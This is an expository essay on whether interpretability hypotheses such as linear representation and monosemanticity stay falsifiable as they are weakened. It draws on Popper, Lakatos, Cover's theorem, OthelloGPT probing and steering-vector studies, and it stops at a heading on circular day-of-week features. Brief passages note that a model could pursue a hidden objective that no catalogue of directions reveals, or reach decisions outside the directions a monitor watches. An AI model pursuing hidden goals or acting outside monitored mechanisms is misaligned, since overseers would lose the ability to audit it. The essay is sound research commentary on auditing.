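# How far interpretability hypotheses can be weakened before they predict nothing

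## What interpretability hypotheses claim and how they are weakened

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by studying its internals. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of stages called layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. Nobody chooses them by hand, so a developer can print out every weight and still not know why the model answers as it does.

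To explain a network's internal numbers, researchers have relied on a few hypotheses about how networks organise information. They first stated these hypotheses boldly, then weakened them after finding counterexamples. Weakening a claim in response to evidence is normal in science and often right, but a claim can be weakened until no experiment could count against it. This is a practical problem for safety audits, in which examiners look inside a model for dangerous goals or behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models in its own right, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims fall short of this standard.

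### Activations, layers and directions

While a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation. These numbers act as coordinates, so an activation of two numbers, say (3, 1), is a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In many layers, each position in the list belongs to one neuron, a unit with its own output. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the same space. We find how far an activation reaches along the arrow by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the arrow (0.6, 0.8), this gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Reading a single neuron is the same calculation with an arrow that points along one axis.

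In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) took such results as evidence that networks in general represent features as directions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input or a step of the computation that the network represents, such as the colour red, a plural noun or a mention of a particular famous person. There is no agreed exact definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and committed to none, though they wrote with one in mind, which defines a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large model.

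Word arithmetic works less reliably than its famous example suggests. Embeddings made with a method called GloVe solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30 percent on a larger one. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) treat this gap as an early warning that whether a direction is found depends on the model, the feature and the data.

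### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 film reviews through a model, records the activations at one layer for each review, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones. If the probe also correctly classifies reviews that weren't used to fit it, then that layer contains information about a review's sentiment that a weighted sum can extract.

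An intervention goes further by changing an activation in the middle of a run and observing the effect on the output. In 2024, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the activation along that direction, the model began writing about the bridge.

Probes and interventions test different things, and Lee, Canby and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates them. A probe can show that a feature has formed in the activations, but it takes an intervention to show that the rest of the network uses it. For example, a probe might accurately detect from one layer's activations whether a sentence is in French, even though the later layers compute the answer without using that information.

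### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably deals with many more properties of text than that. One way around this limit is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks, one of which had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones, but they interfered with each other, so that one active feature looked like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together,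 and a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero can filter out much of the noise.

Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons can also occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts with its own neuron, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition.

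If the meaningful directions do not line up with neurons, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. It expresses an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions, then rebuilds the activation from that combination. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, and training pushes the coefficients of nearly all entries to zero on any given input. Researchers hope each entry will have a recognisable meaning. In the small language model Pythia-70M, for example, they found an entry for words beginning with "w".

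### The three original claims

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent the features they use as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers all of these features, and its weak form covers only some.

In its strongest form, monosemanticity is the claim that each neuron has exactly one meaning. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Such neurons seemed rare in large language models, and they expected them to occur only sometimes, though they expected linearity to be widespread. Researchers later hoped to find single meanings in dictionary entries instead of neurons.

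The modularity claim is that a network's computation divides into separate parts, each with its own function. If this held without exception, a researcher could remove the part that does addition and the model would lose only its ability to add.

An auditor would like all three hypotheses to be true in their strong forms, because they could then look for a hidden objective by going through the directions, reading the label on each unit, and seeing which part of the model's computation it feeds into. Each weakening of the hypotheses makes that search less straightforward.

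### What a claim forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific if it rules out some possible observations. *Science as Falsification* (Popper, 1963) compares two theories that were being discussed in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced, so eclipse photographs showing no displacement would have contradicted it. Alfred Adler's psychology could explain any behaviour. On Adler's account, feelings of inferiority could drive one man to drown a child, to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and another to die trying to save the child, to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Behaviour that fit the theory was therefore not evidence for it, because any other behaviour would have fit too.

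Popper makes the idea exact in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A falsifiable theory divides all conceivable statements of particular fact into those it permits and those it prohibits. The prohibited statements are its potential falsifiers, and the theory's only content is that they are false. We can therefore work out the content of a claim by listing what could not happen if it were true.

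The bold linearity claim, that every feature is a direction, rules out a great deal, because a single feature that a network demonstrably uses and that no direction captures would refute it. The weaker claim that some features are directions rules out only a network in which no feature is a direction.

Falsification takes longer in practice than the logic suggests. *Falsifiability* requires a reproducible effect before a theory counts as refuted, and a probe that fails once may have had too little training data. Predictions also depend on auxiliary hypotheses. When a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together imply something false, logic alone does not determine which of them is wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A defender of linearity can therefore blame the layer, the dataset or the description of the feature, sometimes correctly.

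### Five ways to weaken a claim

Popper listed ways to protect a theory from refutation: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter and, as a last resort, doubting the theorist. Interpretability has its own set, five of which recur.

The simplest way to weaken a hypothesis is to replace "all" with "some". A single counterexample then no longer refutes it, and a critic has to check every candidate instead. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that someone defending a claim about "some features" can answer each counterexample by saying it was never one of the features in question. The search would also have to start again for each new model, because each has its own activation space.

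Another way to weaken a hypothesis is to redefine one of its terms. When researchers trained linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, the probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. The researchers then changed the feature from "black or white" to "mine or yours", and accuracy rose to 99 percent. The new definition could have failed on the same activations, so the change did more than rescue the hypothesis by definition. Popper allows such changes as long as the researcher declares them and tests the revised theory as if it were new. Elhage and colleagues go further and think it important not to fix the definition of "feature" too early. They partly acknowledge the danger in that freedom, noting that even their examples of non-linear representations can pass as linear ones "with more exotic features". If any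 exotic property qualifies as a feature, the linearity claim no longer excludes anything.

Researchers can also narrow a claim to one model, layer or dataset. This doesn't necessarily empty the claim of content, because a narrow claim may be much easier to refute than a vague one. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend narrowing claims this way. They require a claim of linear representation to name the model, the location inside it, the feature, the data and the permitted error. The claim is false if no linear readout achieves that error on that data. However, a result for layer 15 of one model implies nothing about layer 20 or about later models.

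Two different hypotheses can also fit narrow data equally well. In an invented example from Lee, Liu and colleagues, a neuron in a translation model fires for doctors, and in the training sentences every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. "Doctor neuron" and "male neuron" make identical predictions on those sentences, so no experiment confined to them can separate the two hypotheses, even though only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession.

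The fourth way to weaken a hypothesis is to tolerate more error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) counts a feature as recoverable when a decoder, a function that reads features back out of activations, achieves an R² of at least 1 − ε. R² is the share of a feature's variation that the decoder accounts for, and ε is the tolerance. With ε at 0.05, the decoder must account for at least 95 percent of the variation. With ε at 0.5, half is enough, and with ε at 1, a decoder that outputs the feature's average for every activation will pass. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher whose claim fails the threshold cannot quietly restate it in a weaker form.

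Finally, researchers can allow more complex mappings between activations and features. A linear decoder can only take weighted sums of activations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also defines a non-linear kind of superposition, in which a more flexible decoder recovers features that a linear one misses. But there is no natural limit on how flexible the decoder can be, and a powerful enough one could compute the feature itself from whatever information about the input remains in the activation. Its success would reveal little about how the network organises anything.

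### Lakatos's test

Scientists revise theories constantly, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who began as a follower of Popper, wanted to tell good revisions from bad ones. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) therefore judges the whole series of versions rather than a single theory. A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts some new fact that its predecessor did not, while keeping whatever the predecessor got right. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. A series that fails on either count is degenerating. The return of Halley's comet counts as a new fact, because nobody could have calculated when and where it would reappear without Newton's theory. Another example of a known pattern does not count, so someone who knows that swan A is white makes no progress by proposing that all swans are white and then finding that swan B is white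 too.

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics illustrates the contrast with an example from geometry. Euler conjectured that in a polyhedron the number of corners, minus the edges, plus the faces, always equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But if the cube has a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, not touching the outer walls, counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One reply is to declare that hollow solids are not polyhedra. This removes the counterexample but adds no content, which fits what Lakatos calls a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation". A better reply is that each separate closed surface contributes 2, which implies that a cube with two such cavities must give 6. The count does give 24 − 36 + 18 = 6, but it could have contradicted the prediction.

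A revision that only weakens an interpretability claim cannot pass this test, because whatever follows from "some features are directions" already followed from "all features are directions", at least for any network that has features. To pass, the revision must also add something. A finding described by Lee, Canby and colleagues may do this. Relations such as country to capital, whose paired terms often occur together in the training data, tend to be linear, while relations such as company to chief executive, whose pairs occur together less often, tend not to be. This replaces "some" with a condition that yields predictions about relations nobody has tested yet. The Othello redefinition could also pass, since it suggests that shifting an activation along the "mine or yours" direction should change which moves the model treats as legal.

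Lakatos was more willing than Popper to keep a theory that conflicted with some observations. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's mechanics for decades even though it did not correctly predict Mercury's orbit. Researchers can wait for such conflicts to be resolved, but an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe to release cannot wait and needs to know what a hypothesis rules out in its present form.

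### Counting what a linear classifier rules out

Hypotheses differ in how much they rule out. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term "precision" for how strongly an explanation concentrates its predictions on a small part of what an observer might see. For linear classifiers, which include many probes, a theorem gives exactly how much a hypothesis rules out. The theorem is named after Thomas Cover, who applied it to pattern recognition in the 1960s, though Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying geometry to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

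Take N points in a space of d dimensions and give each one a plus or a minus. There are 2^N ways to do so. A linear classifier through the origin picks a direction and labels a point plus if the weighted sum along that direction is positive, minus if it is negative. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that such a classifier can produce is

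L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that a flat boundary can produce yields either one or two labellings when a new point is added. It yields two if a boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight nudge then puts the point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is L(N, d−1). Hence L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

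With ten points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9) = 20 labellings out of 1,024. Geometry gives the same count: a line turning a full circle around the origin sweeps over each of the ten points twice, and one label flips each time. A linear classifier therefore cannot produce the other 1,004 labellings. It could fit labels assigned by coin toss only about 2 percent of the time, so a perfect fit is real evidence.

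Dividing L(N, d) by 2^N gives the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most d − 1 heads. For 5,000 activations from a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this is the probability of at most 4,095 heads in 4,999 tosses. The expected number is about 2,500, so the probability is almost 1. A linear classifier can therefore reproduce almost every one of the 2^5,000 labellings without error. A probe would almost certainly fit all 5,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the feature.

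The share of labellings that a linear classifier can produce drops abruptly as the number of points passes the classifier's capacity. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, puts that capacity at two points per adjustable weight. For 4,096 dimensions, this is 8,192 points, at which the classifier can produce exactly half of all labellings. It can produce about 98 percent of them at 8,000 points and about 1 percent at 8,400.

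Cover extended the same count to curved boundaries by counting their coefficients, so it also shows how much more a complex mapping can fit. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can match random labels on about 200 points. A quadratic surface in the same space has 5,151 coefficients and can match random labels on about 10,300 points. With a dataset of 5,000 examples, fitting the labels is therefore a demanding test for a linear probe but not for a quadratic one, which could fit random labels too.

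Cover also asked what a fitted classifier implies about a new point. He called the point ambiguous if boundaries that classify every training point correctly can disagree about it. With 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, almost every random labelling leaves a new point ambiguous. Ambiguity may be less common with real activations, since examples of one category tend to cluster, an effect that Cover deliberately left out. A probe trained on 5,000 examples can therefore still have learned a real pattern, but the evidence has to come from held-out examples and a comparison probe trained on shuffled labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same distinction to explanations in general. They compare agreement with the data that prompted an explanation to a training-set score, and success on Lakatos's novel predictions to a score on an unseen test set.

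## Are all features linear, or only some?

Elhage and colleagues gave the linear representation hypothesis a more specific form than the phrase "features are directions" suggests. In their version, each feature has its own fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

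Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature and W₁ is its direction. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text in which "cat" has strength 2 and "happy" has strength 1 produces the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). A feature can be a complicated function of the text, but its contribution to the activation can only grow or shrink along one line. The formula therefore rules out a feature whose direction changes as it gets stronger or depends on which other features are present.

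They expected this because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Reading a feature stored in some other way would take several layers, so they thought non-linear storage was generally inefficient. They expected linearity to be widespread, though not necessarily universal, and noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers have since argued about both points.

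### Smith's strong and weak forms

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two readings of the hypothesis in a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while on the strong reading, all of them are, "or the vast majority". Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence that the remaining ones are linear. Sparse autoencoders make this harder to check because they can only return directions, so their output does not show when a feature is something else.

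Smith's definition says that all features, "or the vast majority", are linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues leave out the quoted words when they restate it in their survey, so their strong form covers every feature. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the survey's version but not Smith's. To refute Smith's, a critic would have to show that non-linear features are more than a small minority, which requires counting features, and there is no agreed way to do that.

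Smith's main reason for doubting the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have tacit knowledge, which isn't written down anywhere inside it. A chess player could look up a stored rule for how the knight moves and apply it, but applying a rule is itself a skill, and if every skill needed another stored rule, the process would never end. At some point the system must just behave as the rule requires. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it picks a move because that move came out better in a search 200 moves deep, there may be no place in the program that holds the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that competence doesn't require an explicit representation.

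Whether tacit knowledge refutes the strong form depends on the definition of a feature. If a feature is anything the network knows, one tacitly known rule is a counterexample. If a feature is a variable that the network computes along the way, a tacit rule isn't a feature, and the strong form could be true even if no direction represented the rule. Smith points out that animals behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal. This is a problem for an auditor under either definition, because a model could pursue an objective in the same way, and a complete catalogue of its directions would not list that objective. Smith concludes that a search for features can find examples of worrying behaviour, but that a guarantee based on a complete catalogue needs much stronger assumptions.

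In the discussion below the essay, Smith also wrote that, under the strong form, a large enough and well-tuned sparse autoencoder should settle on a network's true set of linear features, perhaps with a visible jump as researchers vary its settings. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

### Why counterexamples don't touch the weak form

"Some features are directions" is a claim that something exists, so a single good example proves it. Researchers have had such examples for years, and no later finding can refute it. When circles, spirals or other shapes are found in activations, a defender can always exclude them from the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore ask how long anyone should keep calling it a hypothesis.

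According to the survey's count of Google Scholar results, 11 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of them cite the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The weak form can't justify that choice, because a researcher who knows only that some features are linear can't conclude that the feature under study is.

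Evidence about one feature also transfers badly to another, even when both are called "gender". One study of language models asked whether a fixed step leads from "king" to "queen", while another looked at gender bias in whole sentences, such as one that begins with asking a nurse a question. Evidence about one layer can be just as hard to apply to another. The mathematical arguments that training encourages linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model produces its word probabilities, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a full explanation for this. A researcher who cites those arguments to justify a probe halfway through a model is applying them to a layer they don't cover.

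### One feature at a time

The survey's remedy, as mentioned earlier, is to tie each claim to one feature, at one location in one model, over one distribution of inputs. Specifying the feature means giving the possible labels, a rule that assigns every input its correct label, a way of scoring errors (the loss), and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly readable at that location if there are weights W and an offset b such that

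average loss of (W × activation + b), compared with the correct label, ≤ ε,

where the average runs over the chosen distribution of inputs. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the average loss is simply the error rate, and ε = 0.05 demands at least 95 percent accuracy.

The claim that a model causally uses a representation needs a separate test. The researcher specifies an intervention, which is an exact rule for changing the activation at that location, and applies it. The model uses the representation if its output then changes as it would have if the feature itself had been different.

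A claim in this form can be tested and found false. For example, anyone with the model can check whether a linear readout at layer 4 gives the right answer 95 percent of the time on a certain kind of text. That average has to hold over the whole distribution, so a good fit to the training examples isn't enough, for the reason Cover's theorem gives.

The definition still allows some empty claims. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A readout with every weight set to zero and an offset that makes it always output "absent" is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. If ε is 0.01, the feature therefore counts as linearly readable at every layer of every model, including an untrained one. To exclude this, the tolerance must be stricter than the error of the best constant guess, or the loss must penalise missed cases more heavily. The problem is especially likely in audits,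 because the behaviour auditors look for is rare in ordinary text. The test for causal use is also incomplete, because it sets no tolerance, so the researcher has to decide in advance how often the output must change as predicted.

### Othello

The best-studied single-feature claim concerns OthelloGPT, a small language model with eight layers and 512 dimensions. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc enclosed between two of the opponent's discs changes colour. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that non-linear probes could nevertheless recover the position of the discs from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, so the board looked like a counterexample to linearity.

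Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then switched the labels from "black or white" to "mine or yours", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move. In both versions a square could also be empty. They tested the probes on 1,000 games not used to fit them.

| Method | Accuracy across the layers |
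|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Always guessing the likeliest state of the square | 62% |
| Linear probe, black or white | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe, black or white | 63–99% |
| Linear probe, mine or yours | 91–99.6% |

The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Suppose "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and odd-numbered moves, when Black plays, are +1 and even-numbered moves are −1. Multiplying the two numbers gives the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers gets all four combinations right, so a linear probe can read "mine" perfectly and still fail on "black", while a non-linear probe can do the multiplication.

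The same arithmetic shows why researchers have to specify the dataset when they claim that a feature is or isn't linear. On odd-numbered moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for black discs would succeed there. With the same model and layer, it fails only on a dataset that mixes the two players' turns.

### When a new definition is a discovery

Popper worried about moves like changing the labels after a failed test. In this case, there is good evidence that the change reflected a discovery, and the most important evidence comes from interventions.

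Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and, in each, added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activations to flip the disc on one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average was 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 that a more complicated method based on non-linear probes had achieved. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

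Some evidence came from attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the current one and played no part in the choice of labels. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also supports the probing result, reporting accuracies between 90.8 and 99.5 percent for the same relabelling.

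A researcher who tries enough relabellings can probably find one under which a given activation is linear, but reporting only that one would rescue the hypothesis while revealing little about the network. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary physics model. Suppose one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation, but not in distance itself. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". No experiment can decide between the two descriptions, since each can be calculated from the other. The survey's definition avoids this dispute by requiring researchers to specify the quantity they mean. They should also report how many quantities they tried, since the definition doesn't limit the number.

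The "mine or yours" labelling at least has a rationale that doesn't depend on the probes. The rules for a legal move are the same for both players, so a network that predicts moves for both can use one procedure if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seemed obvious only in hindsight.

Even this successful claim doesn't cover everything the model does. From about move 30 onwards, the model often had the correct legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable, so it can't have derived those moves from the finished board. Editing the model's board representation still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms operate side by side. The board directions do causally affect the model's predictions, but the model may also reach decisions in other ways,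 which someone monitoring only those directions could miss.

### Getting back to a general claim

Confirming that a hundred individual features are linear gives an auditor no basis for predicting whether the next one is. To keep a general claim, researchers have to specify which features will be linear, using criteria they can check without first testing for linearity.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, propose such a condition for factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it converts its activation for Miles Davis, through many non-linear layers, into a final activation that yields "trumpet". They asked whether a single matrix and offset could replace all those layers for every musician. They computed the matrix from the model's derivatives,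 which describe how the output responds to a small change in the input, rather than fitting it to the answers. They averaged the derivatives over eight examples and adjusted the matrix's scale for each relation. To test the matrix, they used it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

They then counted how often the two terms of each pair appeared together in the training data. For the language model OLMo-7B, this meant searching about 2 trillion word fragments for some 10,000 terms. Across relations, the correlation between this count and the causality score was 0.82. Once the average count passed a threshold, whether early or late in training, the causality score was typically above 0.9. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion weights),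 and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

This revision does what Lakatos asked for, because it led to a prediction that does not follow from "some features are linear". If frequency goes with linearity, then measuring linearity should help estimate how often terms appear in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a predictor on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on different data. It estimated the number of appearances to within a factor of ten for 65 percent of the terms tested, compared with 42 percent for a predictor based on the model's confidence in its answers and 31 percent for guessing the average. The advantage was much smaller from GPT-J to OLMo-7B, at 49 percent against 41. Some estimates were far off. For example, the predictor estimated 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times.

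The frequency threshold works better as a sufficient condition for linearity than as a necessary one. Merullo and colleagues write in their summary that linear relations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which allows rare relations to be linear as well. In their conclusion, however, they write that relations below the threshold will not be linear. Only the first version fits comfortably with their wording about exceptions, and it rules out only frequent relations with no good linear approximation. Rare relations remain unexplained. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time, although the causality score was 44 percent and a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in some other way.

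The evidence is also only a correlation, and the thresholds come from three models, so the threshold for a fourth is unknown until someone measures it. "Linear" also has a looser meaning here, because a whole matrix has replaced a single direction. The rule predicts least about things that were rare in training, and an auditor would want to know about those.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, add content in another way, by predicting how linear a feature will become. They consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The step from circle to square can be measured among the red shapes and again among the blue ones. If the two steps point the same way, their cosine similarity is 1 and shape is perfectly linear. For a simplified network without non-linear steps, they prove that at the end of training this similarity is

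(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ compares the part of the shape difference in the inputs that reverses with colour to the part that stays the same. ν_y is the same comparison for the network's target outputs. With νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the similarity should be 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the target outputs don't mix shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and the similarity should be 1.

The proof assumes only two concepts and a very symmetrical dataset, so we shouldn't expect the formula to hold exactly in a language model. Yang and colleagues prove a related result that is easier to test. In networks with non-linearities, the steps are less well aligned just after a non-linearity than just before it. They found evidence of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing non-linearities made linear probes generalise better. A claim that features are "more or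 less linear" is normally hard to refute, but this version predicts where in the network they should be more linear and where less.

### Storing a feature and reading it

So far "linear" has covered two different ideas. The formula of Elhage and colleagues describes how features are stored by adding up to an activation, while a linear probe reads them back out. Elhage and colleagues treated easy reading as a benefit of linear storage. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear reading is a considerably stronger requirement than linear storage.

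Suppose a model has m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text. How many dimensions does a layer need? If any method of reading is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from few measurements, give an answer proportional to

k × ln(m/k).

The reading method looks for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation. This recovers the features exactly, but it is a search and no weighted sum can carry it out. For linear reading within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to

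(k² / ln k) × ln(m/k),

and that a number proportional to k² × ln m is enough.

With m = 1 billion features, k = 100 of them present at a time, and constants of proportionality ignored, non-linear reading needs about 100 × ln(10,000,000), or 1,600 dimensions. The lower bound for linear reading is (10,000 / 4.6) × 16.1, or about 35,000. With a million features, the same formulas give about 920 and 20,000, but these figures only illustrate the gap, because the proof doesn't cover them. It requires an error tolerance above k^1.5 × √5 / √m, which is 2.24 for a million features, while the features themselves only range from −1 to 1. For a billion features, the tolerance only has to exceed 0.07.

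The square of k comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. If 100 features are present and the total error must stay below 0.1, each can safely contribute only about 0.001. The overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so cutting it by a factor of k takes k² times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better than random directions. With too few dimensions, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text containing those k features pushes the error over the limit.

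For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a billion possible features, the same formulas give about 270 simultaneous features if reading can be non-linear and about 28 if it must be linear. The constants could change both numbers considerably, but the claim that all features are linearly readable implies a much lower limit on simultaneous features than the claim that they are all stored linearly. A linear probe can therefore fail on a feature that the network stores as a direction. Adding an offset and a threshold to the probe, as a neuron in the next layer would, doesn't significantly raise the limit, so later layers would need several steps to extract such a feature.

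A feature can also be stored along one direction and read along another. In the example with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the activation was (2.6, 0.8) and the true strength of "cat" was 2. Measuring along the "cat" direction gives 2.6, because "happy" adds 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, since it is perpendicular to "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that in high dimensions a feature's storage and probe directions can be almost perpendicular. The two directions must nearly coincide if all these vectors have length close to 1, but the hypothesis doesn't require those lengths. A researcher who has found a direction that detects a feature therefore can't assume that adding it to the activations will produce the feature.

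### Steering vectors that don't steer

Steering vectors test causal use on a larger scale. To make one, a researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in some behaviour, subtracts one text's activations from the other's, and averages the differences. Adding this average to the activations as the model runs should make the behaviour more likely. If the behaviour corresponds to a single direction that the model uses, the vector should work on nearly every input.

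Steering is often unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, summarises 2024 tests by Tan and colleagues in which steering worked on average for many behaviours but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Some behaviours could not be steered at all. Braun then studied 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits with the model Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can measure both before steering to see whether it may be unreliable.

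Braun concludes that unreliable steering vectors fail because a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents those behaviours. That is plausible, but the evidence also fits other explanations. The paired texts may differ in more than the intended behaviour, in which case the average mixes several directions. Something similar may explain why Braun found that seven wordings of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. A label such as a personality trait may also not correspond to any single feature in the model, linear or otherwise. One of the researchers who worked on the 2024 tests commented under Smith's essay that the failures were weak evidence against the strong form, but that this was not a rigorous conclusion.

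For an auditor, the steering failures are direct evidence against a narrower claim, that adding a given vector to a given model reliably changes a given behaviour. A developer who proposes to suppress a dangerous tendency by steering is making this kind of claim, and successfully steering a different behaviour does not support it.

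## Circular and layered representations, and the redefinition of linearity

Days of the week don't fit easily along a single direction, because Sunday comes just before Monday and a straight line would put them at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days in a circle, and argued that the circle is one feature that needs two dimensions. Their finding prompted a debate about what "linear" should mean.

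### Seven days on a circle

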